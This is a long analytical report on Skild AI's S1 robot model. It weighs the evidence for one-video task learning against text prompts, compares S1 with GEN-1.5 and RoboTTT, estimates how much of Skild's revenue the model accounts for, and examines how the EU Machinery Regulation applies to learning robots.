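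If each step succeeds or fails independently, raising the success rate per step from 66% to 86% would raise the share of ten-step tasks a robot finishes from 1.6% to 22%. Even 22% is too low for most jobs, so neither method had made the robot reliable on these tasks. Skild expects the gap between the two methods to shrink as it pre-trains on more data.

Skild post-trained only the text-prompted model, which started from 9%. The video-prompted model may be the most useful one to post-train, because it would start from 66% and might reach 86% with far fewer than 2,000 examples. Skild plans for customers to start with a video and post-train later, so testing this combination would show how much work that plan saves.

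### How good is the study?

The large gap on unseen tasks is probably real. Skild changed only the prompt, whereas many comparisons between robot models change several things at once, such as the robot, the data and the size of the network. Skild also published results that do not favour S1, including the text-prompted model's lead at 1,000 hours and the better score after post-training.

Its exact size is less certain. DataNorth notes that Skild has not released the benchmark and gives no trial counts, error bars or outside baseline. Even if Skild had graded only 20 independent steps per model, the gap between 66% and 9% would be too wide to blame on luck. The text-prompted model's lead at 1,000 hours is much less secure, because two equally good models graded on 100 independent steps each would differ by ten points or more about one time in six.

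DataNorth nevertheless concludes from this lead that text prompts are the better choice below roughly 1,000 hours of data. One comparison with an unknown number of trials is weak support for that conclusion. But Skild's explanation, that a model with little data can rely too heavily on irrelevant details in a video, makes the result more believable.

The number of tasks matters as well as the number of steps, because steps within a task tend to succeed or fail together. A thousand graded steps from four tasks would be weaker evidence of how S1 handles new tasks than a thousand steps from 100 tasks. Skild shows four long unseen tasks in its videos but doesn't say how many were in the benchmark.

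The text prompt is another weakness of the comparison. A video of someone making pour-over coffee shows every action in order, while a sentence such as "make pour-over coffee" leaves the robot to work out the order. Skild has not published the instructions it used. If they were short, the 9% result partly reflects missing information, and a written instruction for each step would have been a fairer test. In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (2026), Paxton, a robotics writer, argues that supplying this missing detail is the point of using video. That is a good reason to prefer video in practice, but it also means the sevenfold difference reflects how much information the prompt contains as well as how well the model uses it.

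Skild's text-prompted model may not be the best of its kind. Many VLAs start from a network already trained on images and text from the internet, which helps them interpret instructions, but Skild does not say whether its model did. Comparing S1 with a rival's model would help address this, though the two models would no longer have matched training data.

Skild decided which tasks were "unseen", or absent from its data, and outsiders cannot check this. In the pancake example, Pathak did not explain how the team searched its data for flipping. A search of written labels would miss an unlabelled clip of someone turning over toast. Such a search is also easier for one distinctive movement than for a task like kit assembly, which combines many ordinary ones. Skild's definition of "unseen" covers both new movements and new combinations of familiar ones. A 66% score on new combinations would be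 less impressive than the same score on new movements, but Skild does not report the two separately.

### How does S1 compare with GEN-1.5 and RoboTTT?

Two other teams published one-demonstration results within about a month of S1. Their success rates look similar to Skild's, but they measured different things.

| | Skild's study | GEN-1.5 | RoboTTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Video of the task | Sensor data and movements, 3 to 12 seconds | Video of a person |
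| Weights while working | Fixed | Fixed | A small set changes |
| Tasks | Unseen, 4 to 8 minutes according to Kira | Ten short tasks | New versions of a trained task, about 1 minute |
| Result | 66% | 59% | 6 of 10 |
| What counts as success | A single step, with human help between steps | A short task | A whole task |

GEN-1.5 comes from Generalist AI, another developer of robot foundation models. The company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes ten tasks such as opening jars, working zippers and taking money out of a wallet. The prompt usually includes movements as well as images, recorded with a pair of hand-held grippers or by the robot itself, so it provides more information than a plain video. In some cases, a robot could also copy a person who used bare hands in front of its cameras.

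The average success rate was 59%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. It rose to 83% after the company updated the model's weights in ten small training steps, using five minutes of data for each task, or about 50 demonstrations. Generalist AI calls the tasks "simple and short-horizon" and the one-demonstration success rates "modest", and says that skills learned from a prompt are more brittle than those learned by fine-tuning.

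A GEN-1.5 task is about as long as one step of an S1 task. A ten-minute job divided into 24 steps has steps of 25 seconds, and unzipping a pouch could easily be one of them. So GEN-1.5's 59% success on short tasks and S1's 66% on single steps may reflect similar skill. S1 must also keep track of a long sequence, which is harder. GEN-1.5 can join two prompts together, for example to unzip a pouch and then take money out of it, but its memory holds only 30 seconds, including the demonstration, so it cannot take a six-minute video as its prompt. On the other hand, Generalist AI reports no human help.

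GEN-1.5 improved greatly, to 83%, with about 50 short demonstrations per task, while Skild's text-prompted model needed 380 long ones to reach 66%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the number of examples that one video replaces depends on how quickly the model trained on those examples learns.

Skild trained S1 specifically to follow demonstrations. Generalist AI did not train GEN-1.5 specifically for this, and says the ability emerged from pre-training. Paxton writes that the ability does not seem to arise naturally in robot models, which is hard to reconcile with Generalist AI's account. Neither company has released its model, so outsiders can't investigate the difference.

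Generalist AI is also less definite about what its model had seen. It says it did not add the test tasks to the pre-training data, but it chose them without checking what those data contained, so some may have been familiar to the model. For a separate experiment, in which a robot lifted a block with a dustpan, the company searched descriptions of 1.9 million scenes for similar activities and published the closest matches. Skild could do the same for the pancake task.

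*RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough published tests of the three. It describes a way to give a robot model a memory of about four and a half minutes. Most of the researchers work at NVIDIA, and one of the project's leaders is Jim Fan, whom Skild quotes on the limits of in-context learning.

The model has ordinary weights, which stay fixed while the robot works, and a small network whose "fast weights" change constantly. At each moment, the network tries to predict one encoding of the robot's latest input from another. It then adjusts its weights to reduce the error:

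Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η × ∇L

W is the fast weights and L is the prediction error. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Over time, the fast weights build up a compressed record of what the robot has seen and done. They reset to the same starting values before each run, so they serve as memory for one job, not as lasting training.

For the one-video test, Jiang and colleagues used a toy circuit kit that a robot can assemble into 80 versions. They trained the model on 20 versions, with 5 to 20 human videos of each, and tested it on others. Every prompt had the same text, "assemble circuit", so only the video showed which version to build. The robot completed 6 of 10 assemblies, while a model with an older kind of memory completed none.

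This is an easier test of novelty than Skild's because the robot had already practised assembling circuits and only the arrangement was new. But the measure of success is stricter, since the robot had to finish the whole assembly. With only ten trials, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Readers can calculate this range only because the researchers published the count.

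In a separate test with written instructions, the RoboTTT model completed 13 of 20 circuits (65%), about the same as the 60% with a video. Text can evidently work well when a sentence can specify the job and the robot has practised similar jobs, which fits Skild's results for seen tasks.

The paper also shows that partial scores can be much higher than the share of runs the robot finishes. Jiang and colleagues gave each run a completion score, which includes credit for part of a task, and separately counted the runs in which the robot finished everything. The three tasks they scored this way were assembling the circuit, a toy car, and a ten-stage robot toy that takes about five minutes. The last column below shows the average completion rate across the three.

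| Model | Average completion score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTTT | 79% | 43% |
| Older kind of memory | 56% | 18% |
| No memory | 42% | 10% |

RoboTTT finished the five-minute task in 2 of 10 attempts, and the other models never finished it. In the one-video circuit test, the model with the older memory scored 33% without finishing any circuits. These scores differ from Skild's per-step rate, and neither should be converted into the other. They show that a robot can get most of a job right and still usually fail to finish it.

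Jiang and colleagues also counted recoveries, which Skild showed only in videos. After the robot fitted a part to the toy car, a person removed it, and the robot had to notice and put it back. RoboTTT did so in 33 of 40 trials, compared with 21 of 40 for the model without memory. The researchers had trained the models on 30 minutes of similar interruptions. Skild says S1 needed no such data to recover, but that result is less impressive because Skild hasn't published how often the recoveries worked.

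Paxton also mentions one-demonstration work by Rhoda, a robotics startup, and Ant Group's robotics team, so the evidence for the general idea does not come from Skild alone. Paxton says the recent work shows "conclusively" that the method can scale to general manipulation. That seems too strong when much of the evidence comes from companies testing their own unreleased models. Still, the number of similar results makes it unlikely that Skild's is a fluke.

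### Independent tests

No outside group appears to have published a test of S1. DataNorth reported in August that the model had no downloadable weights and no public interface, so an outsider would need Skild's help to run it.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a shared test designed to compare general-purpose models on real robots without fixing the tasks or the location. It relies on a network of evaluators in different places. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, volunteers compare models in pairs, but some did not complete all their assigned evaluations. The ranking now marks models with too few results. By 17 July 2026, the project had collected 10,783 robot runs in 3,883 sessions, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026).

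Testing S1 in RoboArena would require some changes. RoboArena's data include written instructions, so an evaluator would also need to record a video of each task, which would take a few minutes. The results would show whether a video helps when someone outside Skild chooses the task.

NVIDIA runs a second ranking, RoboLab, and says its results correlate strongly with RoboArena's. NVIDIA publishes the number of successes and attempts for each model, including poor results for its own GR00T N1.6, which succeeded in 42 of 420 trials in one group of tests, 42 of 840 in another and 6 of 220 in the third. Skild could publish its results in the same form without revealing anything about how S1 works.

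A third possibility is a commercial tester such as the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the firm gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model practised five times on each of ten household and industrial tasks, kept only its notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. The scores can't be compared with S1's 66%, because the robot was simulated and the models had practised each task. But the firm also tests models on physical robot arms in its own laboratory, which is closer to the kind of test S1 would need.

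An outside test could also settle the argument about unseen tasks. Skild would supply a finished version of S1, and the testers would then invent jobs, using objects they made themselves if necessary. They would record one video of each job, let the robot try it 20 times without help, and count how many times it completed the job.

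## How much of the revenue comes from one-video learning?

One-video learning probably accounted for very little of the revenue, at least by September. Skild has not broken down its revenue by model, so this is an inference from the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About November 2025 | First commercial deployment |
| 14 January 2026 | Skild reports about $30 million of "live revenue" |
| About late February 2026 | One-video learning first works on short tasks in Skild's laboratory |
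| 19 March 2026 | Skild describes the Houston project, using a fine-tuned earlier model |
| 25 August 2026 | Skild announces S1 |
| 10 September 2026 | Skild announces the $100 million run rate |
| 18 September 2026 | Crow reports Gupta's statement that S1 should be ready to install in 2027 |

If revenue grew smoothly between the January and September figures, the run rate was already $92 million to $95 million on the day Skild announced S1. Even if all the growth after that came from S1, the model would account for only 5% to 8% of the total. If Skild calculated the run rate by multiplying August's revenue by 12, S1 had even less time to contribute, because it was public for only the last seven days of that month.

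Some customers may have used S1 before it was announced on 25 August. But Skild AI says it "first saw signs of life for short-horizon tasks" only about six months earlier, and it then had to extend the method to longer ones. The run rate in late February was probably around $40 million, so Skild could have added at most about $60 million since one-video learning first worked. One-video learning likely accounts for far less than that, because few customers would pay for a model at such an early stage.

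Skild also had most of its robots in place before S1 came out. On 24 August, The Next Web quoted Gupta saying that hundreds of robots were already working in factories and warehouses, the same rough number that appeared with the revenue figure in September. In that interview, Gupta described it as a "hope" that a model could become "very, very robust" after zero or one example of a new task. Skild was still using teleoperation and deployment data to fine-tune its model for specific jobs.

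S1 could have contributed more if the $100 million includes signed contracts for robots that are not yet working. A customer might have signed because of a private demonstration of S1. Pathak told Wessling in August that S1 was "helping us move faster to acquire more customers". Skild has not said how many customers it won this way.

### Is S1 in commercial use?

On 25 August, Skild wrote that S1 was "already at work with our commercial partners". On 31 August, Wessling quoted Pathak as saying that Skild would show "in the coming weeks" how S1 was "already helping in production". The company's 10 September revenue post mentions S1 only in describing Sumitomo's planned project and Mitsui's pilot. Gupta then gave 2027 as the installation date.

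The later statements are more specific, so they are probably more reliable. S1 was in tests and pilots in September, and some customers may have been paying for those. "Helping in production" is harder to reconcile with installation in 2027, unless Pathak meant trials inside a working factory.

Skild's descriptions of other projects are similarly loose. On 18 September, Crow reported that Gupta said the company's software had made its way into Pittsburgh International Airport. Eleven days later, Robotics Tomorrow's *Pittsburgh tech powers aviation industry innovation* (2026) described a trial there that passengers "may soon notice", with up to four quadruped robots that will first measure air quality and may later look for spills and full bins. The airport may have had an earlier Skild project, but this one is a test. It also involves moving around the airport, while every success rate Skild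 has published for S1 comes from handling objects.

Skild does not appear to have announced a full commercial installation of S1 between October and early December. Pathak spoke at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October, and TechCrunch's *Skild AI hits $100M in annual revenue* (2026) repeated the September revenue figure. In November, Skild announced STEEL, software for simulating rigid objects, which should speed up robot training.

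### The Houston factory

The most detailed evidence of S1 in a customer's factory comes from Houston. Skild AI's *The Reindustrial Revolution* (2026) lists the steps of the assembly task there. A two-armed robot places a busbar, adds a part called a limit block, drives 16 screws, and removes the block. The task takes several minutes, and the robot has to adjust its aim when the parts shift.

In March, people were still doing this job on Foxconn's line. For the robot in its video from that month, Skild had fine-tuned its earlier model on "a small amount of robot data" rather than teaching it the task from one demonstration. Skild said this data need not come from a real robot. The model also had a memory to help with long tasks, presumably by keeping track of which screws it had already driven. The company planned to fine-tune the model this way for any new industrial task. The Houston work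 therefore began as an ordinary post-training project, five months before Skild announced S1.

By September, Skild had tested S1 at the factory. Crow reports that the earlier model needed three days of data collection to reach 95% accuracy. Gupta said three hours of data were enough with S1, and "today we're getting 98.9%". These figures presumably come from the NVIDIA factory, since they follow Gupta's remark about it, but Crow does not name the task.

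The statement could mean that S1 reached 98.9% with three hours of data. It could also mean that S1 matched the earlier model's 95% with three hours of data and improved later, perhaps with more data or further engineering. The word "today" slightly favours the second reading.

Three hours of data is 30 times the length of the six-minute video in the plant-potting test. Gupta did not say how Skild used the data, but that much data suggests post-training. If so, the Houston result is evidence that S1 is a better starting point for further training, not that it can do factory work after one demonstration.

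This would still be a useful improvement. Three eight-hour days is 24 hours, so S1 would have cut data collection by a factor of eight. But at an assumed $50 an hour for the person recording the data, saving 21 hours of labour is worth only about $1,000, against average revenue of $1.7 million per customer. S1 would have to save money in other ways, such as shortening a factory's downtime or making frequent product changes manageable. NVIDIA's servers are a good example, because Skild says the assembly work changes with every product cycle.

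Gupta also did not say what the accuracy figures measure. If one assembly takes five minutes, a robot completes 96 in an eight-hour shift. Each assembly has 19 steps: placing the busbar, adding the limit block, driving the 16 screws and removing the block. The table shows how many failures a factory should expect under each interpretation of the figures.

| What the percentage counts | Earlier model at 95% | S1 at 98.9% |
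|---|---|---|
| Whole assemblies | 5 failures per shift | 1 failure per shift |
| Single steps | 91 failures per shift | 20 failures per shift |

S1 fails about four and a half times less often on both readings. But a factory might accept one failure per shift, while 20 would keep an employee busy. The figures also don't include the number of attempts or the working speed.

Other companies report similar or better numbers from industrial work. The Reuters article *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (Chen and Baptista, 2026) reports that the battery maker CATL uses robots from the startup Spirit AI to connect flexible wires during battery tests, with insertion success above 99%. DexForce, another Chinese developer, claims more than 99.9% in certain precision operations and says it can prepare some industrial tasks in six to eight hours. The tasks differ too much to rank the results,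 but 98.9% after three hours would not make S1 clearly better than its competitors.

Foxconn also has another option in GR00T 2, an open robot model that NVIDIA introduced in November. Foxconn was among the first companies to try it, for automating server manufacturing. NVIDIA reports an average success rate of 71% across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each and 95% after five, according to Digital Ground Media's *NVIDIA reveals how robots learn precision tasks through simulation* (2026). These tasks may be much easier than Skild's, and it is unclear whether Foxconn is using GR00T 2 in Houston. But NVIDIA, Skild's investor and factory partner, now offers a model that also learns from very few demonstrations, which could make it harder for Skild to charge extra for this ability.

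### From a demonstration to production

One-video learning speeds up the first success at a task, which may be a small part of the work. In Skild's egg-cooking project, cooking the first egg took a week, and making the cooking reliable took two more months. If S1 had cut the first week to a few minutes and changed nothing else, the project would still have taken about two months.

Skild AI writes that "the last 5% of performance" takes far more effort than the first 95%. The limited figures for its earlier models fit this. NVIDIA says the Skild Brain could reach 60% to 80% task performance within hours of data collection, while Gupta put the time to reach 95% at three days. The two figures may refer to different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of how the effort grows.

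To change Skild's business, S1 would have to shorten this later stage too. The Houston figures are the best sign that it can, so it matters a great deal what they count. Skild's laboratory results are little evidence of this, since S1 got only 66% of steps right on unseen tasks.

The need for speed makes the later stage harder. S1 often recovers from a mistake by trying again, which raises its success rate but takes time. Suppose a production line allows five minutes for an assembly and the robot normally needs four minutes and 40 seconds. If each repeated screw takes 15 seconds, the robot has time for one retry. A second would make it finish ten seconds late, and the next station would have to wait. A test that counted only finished assemblies would record both as successes. Skild has not published cycle times for S1 in Houston or in its laboratory.

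Skild accepts that some customers will need further training after the video prompt. Takahashi called the company's soccer robot a "post-training result". Soccer is an extreme case, but a customer who needs very high speed and reliability is unlikely to get them from a prompt alone.

Much of the deployment work also remains even with a better model. Skild's list of questions includes who installs the robot, who repairs it, and who updates it when the customer's process changes. At Pittsburgh's airport, Skild will handle installation, mapping, supervision and monitoring for up to four robots, and train the airport's staff. Gupta told The Next Web that robots have to go into service "one by one", unlike an app that millions of people can start using at once. If customers pay separately for this work, that revenue doesn't come from one-video learning.

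Skild thinks demonstrations can hinder deployment. It argues that if a company celebrates videos of a robot that works half the time, the people fixing the failures get less attention, and ambitious employees will prefer to make videos. Skild says it rewards deployment instead. But it introduced S1 mainly with videos of pancakes, plants and coffee, and has published far less about the model's work for customers.

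The consultant Georg Stieler made a similar distinction when Chen and Baptista asked him about a breakthrough in robotics. He thought optimists might be right about when a model would first handle many unfamiliar tasks in demonstrations, but he "would add years, not months" before a customer could count on it.

### Do deployments improve the general model?

Even if S1 earned little of the $100 million, the customers behind that revenue could help Skild improve S1. Gupta told The Next Web that "whoever has the deployment advantage will also get the data advantage". Data from these customers would also help with a problem Skild described in March. Robots need data to become capable, but only capable robots get the jobs that produce it. Skild's answer is to move gradually from factories towards homes, using data from each stage for the next.

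Skild partly agrees with the opposing view that a working robot repeats itself too much for its data to be useful. If a robot can reliably open a certain bottle cap, thousands more recordings of the same movement will teach it almost nothing.

Skild replies that the same recordings can help a different model. It starts with a general model and trains copies of it for particular jobs. It then puts the data from all those jobs back into the general model, which should make the next copy easier to train. The company compares this to a high-school student who could earn doctorates in physics, chemistry and mathematics in parallel lives and then bring all the knowledge back to the original life. The comparison explains the plan well, but it assumes Skild can do the hard part, which is combining narrow skills without losing any.

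Skild should be able to collect enough data, but getting enough variety will be harder. If 500 robots each worked one shift each workday, they would produce about a million hours of data a year, ten times the largest dataset in Skild's comparison of video and text prompts. But if each of Skild's 60 customers used robots for two jobs, those hours would cover only 120 jobs. Skild says that S1 learns to use demonstrations because its training tasks are so varied. If that is right, one robot doing a new job would help the general model more than 100 extra robots driving screws in Houston. Skild's data advantage should therefore depend more on how many kinds of work it takes on than on how many robots it runs or how much revenue they bring in.

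Repetitive work also produces rare events, which may be the most useful data it provides. A robot that fails once per shift would record about 250 failures in a working year, including some that no engineer would have thought to stage. Skild's bottle-cap example covers only successful movements, so it isn't evidence against the value of data on rare events. But some manufacturers may not let Skild use footage of their production lines in its general model.

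Skild AI may have only recently started putting deployment data back into its general model. In January, it listed deployment data only under post-training. In August, it described feeding live experience "back into the pre-training pipeline". If the change happened between those dates, the data have had little time to affect the model.

No published measurement settles the argument. In Skild's prompt study, more pre-training data improved the results, but Skild had screened those data for quality and did not say whether any came from customers. Yang Qian, a co-founder of the Chinese developer X Square, told Chen and Baptista that data quality matters more than diversity or volume. If so, that would be a problem for any plan that relies on whatever data customers' robots happen to produce.

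AlphaNIST, a system trained in NVIDIA's simulator, offers some indirect support. Digital Ground Media reports that it learned all 20 tasks on a standard assembly test board with one policy, using about 39 times less computing than separate policies for each task. Related assembly tasks evidently have a lot in common. But developers choose the tasks in a simulation, so this result does not show that recordings from customers' robots would help in the same way.

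If Skild is right, each new job should need less data than the last. The drop from three days to three hours in Houston is the only example it has given. S1 differs from the earlier model in its training method as well as its data, so the robots Skild had already deployed may not have contributed to the improvement.

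## What do European rules require of robots that learn new tasks?

From 20 January 2027, some machines that learn will need a safety assessment by an outside body to be sold in the European Union. A robot running S1 would probably not need one if a separate, conventional system protected the people around it. The Next Web gave a different impression in September, reporting that machinery with "self-evolving behaviour" needs an outside assessment and that the new law "was written around" models that perform tasks absent from their training data.

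The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Its preamble partly supports The Next Web. It describes machinery that works on defined tasks in structured surroundings but "can learn to perform new actions in this context". A robot arm that follows a new video fits that description well. But the regulation requires outside assessment for a much smaller group of machines.

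The Next Web also wrote that the rules would not start for sixteen months, when only about four months remained.

### The start date and the AI Act

No later law appears to have moved the date of 20 January 2027. Industry groups asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to postpone the cybersecurity and AI requirements, according to IBF Solutions' *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI regulations*. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, records that officials foresaw no delay to the cybersecurity part. The European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus IV)* (2026) summarises a separate proposal to amend the Regulation, which aims to simplify reporting. RISE's *Webinar*, a notice from a Swedish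 research institute that autumn, still gives the January date.

High-risk AI in machinery was due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for such systems. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including rules on quality management and on monitoring products after their sale. These must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products begin.

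*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, concludes that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, an opinion article in Social Europe, objects to the change because AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards, and its failure could kill or injure someone. Whether workers lose any protection depends on the requirements the Commission writes. Until those apply, the Machinery Regulation's existing provisions on learning machines will matter most.

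### Which learning machines need an outside assessment?

Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves. They identify the hazards, reduce the risks, keep technical documents and attach the CE mark, which declares that the product meets EU requirements. For six categories of product, they must also involve a notified body, an organisation with official authority to assess products. Two of the six concern machine learning:

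- Safety components that a company sells separately and that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".
- Machinery with a built-in system of this kind that nobody has sold separately. The notified body then assesses only that system, not the whole machine.

A safety function is one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A camera system that learns to recognise people and stops the arm when someone reaches in performs a safety function, but a model that works out how to pot a plant does not, even though its mistakes could hurt someone. The European Union confirms in the preamble that the provisions on outside assessment of software cover only learning systems that ensure safety functions, a condition The Next Web left out.

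A manufacturer that needs a notified body can choose to have it examine a sample of the design, approve and supervise the manufacturer's quality system, or check each machine individually. The quality-system route probably suits a company that updates its model often, because each new version might otherwise need another examination.

Learning machines that perform no safety function still have to meet extra requirements. The European Union applies these to machinery with self-evolving behaviour or logic that can operate with varying levels of autonomy:

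- The control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space".
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.
- Where relevant, the machine must communicate to operators what it is going to do and why.

The last requirement could be difficult for S1, which apparently matches a video to the scene without writing out a plan.

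Inspectors may also have trouble understanding how such a machine works. National authorities can ask any manufacturer for source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as something people can read. But S1's behaviour depends largely on its weights, which are only numbers, so an inspector would learn more by testing the robot.

### Does S1 have self-evolving behaviour?

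The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of the term, which may cover far more than many technologists assume. Official guidance does not yet settle what it covers. The Commission's machinery experts approved four chapters of a non-binding guide on 5 November 2026, including one on cybersecurity and control systems. But according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the group drafting the guide had not yet fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

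S1 arguably does not count as "self-evolving", because its weights are fixed and its behaviour changes when a person decides to change it. Showing it a video does not alter the software, so on this view the video is an instruction, much like a new program for a conventional robot.

However, the Regulation refers to evolving behaviour "or logic", so a machine's behaviour might evolve even if its software stays the same. When an operator shows S1 a video of a task, the model works out the movements itself, whereas a conventional arm follows movements the operator has programmed. The manufacturer may never have tested that task. Lawmakers gave data dependency, opacity and autonomy among their reasons for treating safety systems that learn more strictly, and S1 has all three. They also exempted software "incapable of learning or evolving" that its developers programmed only for certain automated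 functions. Skild sells S1 as a model that learns, so it would struggle to describe S1 that way.

The first argument seems slightly stronger for a robot that only follows videos, because otherwise the "self" in "self-evolving" would add little meaning. It is weaker for a robot that adapts without being told to. Skild's LocoFormer, also with fixed weights, changed how a robot walked after researchers locked its knee, and no person had chosen the new gait. A cautious manufacturer would meet the extra requirements in both cases. Keeping a robot inside its planned workspace is sensible whichever argument is right.

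### What if a separate system protects people?

For example, a laser scanner might monitor the floor around a robot arm. If someone comes within two metres, a safety controller with fixed rules cuts power to the motors, regardless of S1's commands. In this setup S1 performs no safety function, so the two categories for machine learning don't apply. The manufacturer can carry out the assessment alone unless the machine is on the Regulation's list for another reason.

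Lawmakers took a similar approach in the AI Act. The European Union explains in the omnibus that AI intended solely for automation or better performance does not fulfil a safety function, even inside a regulated product. That explanation belongs to a different law, so it is only a guide to what the same words mean for machinery.

The scanner and safety controller have their own rules. Their makers can assess them without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards (official European technical standards) that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission warned in April that makers could need a notified body if the standards don't cover all the cybersecurity requirements. A company setting up a robot would normally buy these parts already assessed.

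If the robot instead relied on S1 to notice a hand and stop, S1 would perform a safety function. A notified body would have to assess S1 if it also counted as self-evolving. In principle, the assessment would cover only the system that protects people. But if one neural network both packed boxes and avoided workers, the assessors could hardly examine one ability without the other.

Robot makers have a commercial reason to want this arrangement. The Next Web reports that a wheeled humanoid worked an eight-hour shift at Siemens' plant in Erlangen, Germany, in January, moving about 60 totes an hour beside human staff. A robot that stopped whenever a person came within two metres might spend much of that shift standing still. A learned system that could tell a passing worker from one in danger would waste less time, and lawmakers required outside assessment for this kind of system.

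A scanner doesn't stop a robot from throwing a part beyond the two-metre zone or dropping something that rolls into a walkway. The manufacturer has to deal with those risks too, for example by limiting the arm's speed and the weight it can carry, and putting up a fence.

### A factory shows an arm a new task

For example, a factory in Germany might buy a robot cell in February 2027 from an integrator, a company that builds working systems from other firms' parts. The integrator has combined an arm, a gripper and S1, and sells the cell under its own name for packing boxes. A fence surrounds the arm, and a scanner at the opening stops the arm when anyone walks in. The integrator's instructions allow the factory to teach new packing jobs by video, as long as the objects are solid, weigh no more than 2 kg and stay inside the fence.

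The integrator is the manufacturer, because it built the cell and sold it under its own name. If the factory had bought the parts and built the cell for its own use, the factory would be the manufacturer, with the same duties. Skild would become the manufacturer if it sold a complete robot under its own brand, but not just by supplying S1. If the finished cell came from outside the EU, the company bringing it to the EU market would have to check that the manufacturer had done the assessment.

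In June, a supervisor films someone packing books instead of mugs. The integrator planned for this kind of change and assessed its hazards in advance, so the risk assessment should still hold, and the supervisor does not need a new CE mark for each video.

A different video might go beyond what the integrator planned. The factory becomes the manufacturer of the changed cell if it makes a "substantial modification", which has to meet all of these conditions:

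- Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after its sale or first use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

The table shows how these conditions apply to four videos. This assumes that a new video can count as a digital change to the machine, which is debatable.

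| New task in the video | Did the integrator plan for it? | Effect on safety | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing books | Yes | No new hazard | No |
| Cutting tape with a knife inside the fence | No | New hazard, but the existing fence and scanner are enough | No |
| Lifting 8 kg castings | No | The cell could tip over and needs a stronger base | Yes |
| Handing parts to a worker through the fence | No | New sensors and changes to the safety controller | Yes |

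For the last two, the factory would have to assess the changed cell, prepare the documents and declare on its own responsibility that the cell complies. It would not have to repeat this work for connected machines that the change does not affect.

The knife is a more awkward case because the factory has not become a manufacturer, but it is using the cell in a way the integrator never assessed. National worker-protection rules can still require the factory to deal with the danger, and the Regulation allows such rules.

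A limited family of tasks, with fixed limits on weight, speed, tools and space, is much easier for the integrator to assess than a broad one. If the instructions allowed the factory to teach the arm "any task", every video would be a planned change and none could be a substantial modification. But the integrator would have to assess the risks of every task, from folding towels to pouring acid, before selling the cell. It would also struggle to show that the robot stays within a "defined task".

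The factory can't predict the hazards from the video alone, because S1 sometimes departs from what the person did. Using a cup in place of a watering can is harmless, but a robot that substitutes tools might also pick up a knife left on the bench. The risk assessment therefore has to consider everything the arm can reach and how fast it can move. Limits on speed and reach should come from a controller that S1 cannot override.

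Software updates raise the same questions as videos. The original risk assessment should cover updates that the manufacturer foresees. If Skild installed an unplanned new version that made the cell more dangerous and required changes to the cell's safety system, Skild could become the manufacturer of the modified cell. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group is writing the Commission's guide, and its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) describes "slow progress" after two meetings on substantial modification.

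### Skild's position in Europe

The Next Web reported in September that Skild had not said whether it sells into Europe. Its software could still reach Europe in other companies' machines, since its partners include the European robot makers ABB Robotics and Universal Robots. Those companies, and the integrators that build work cells with their robot arms, would normally have the main legal duties. To meet them, they would need detailed information from Skild about S1's limits and planned updates.

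The success rates that Skild has published for S1 could not replace a safety assessment, because they measure how often the robot completes a step, not how often it puts someone in danger. A robot may swing its arm past a worker's head while packing a mug correctly, or drop the mug inside a fenced area without hurting anyone.
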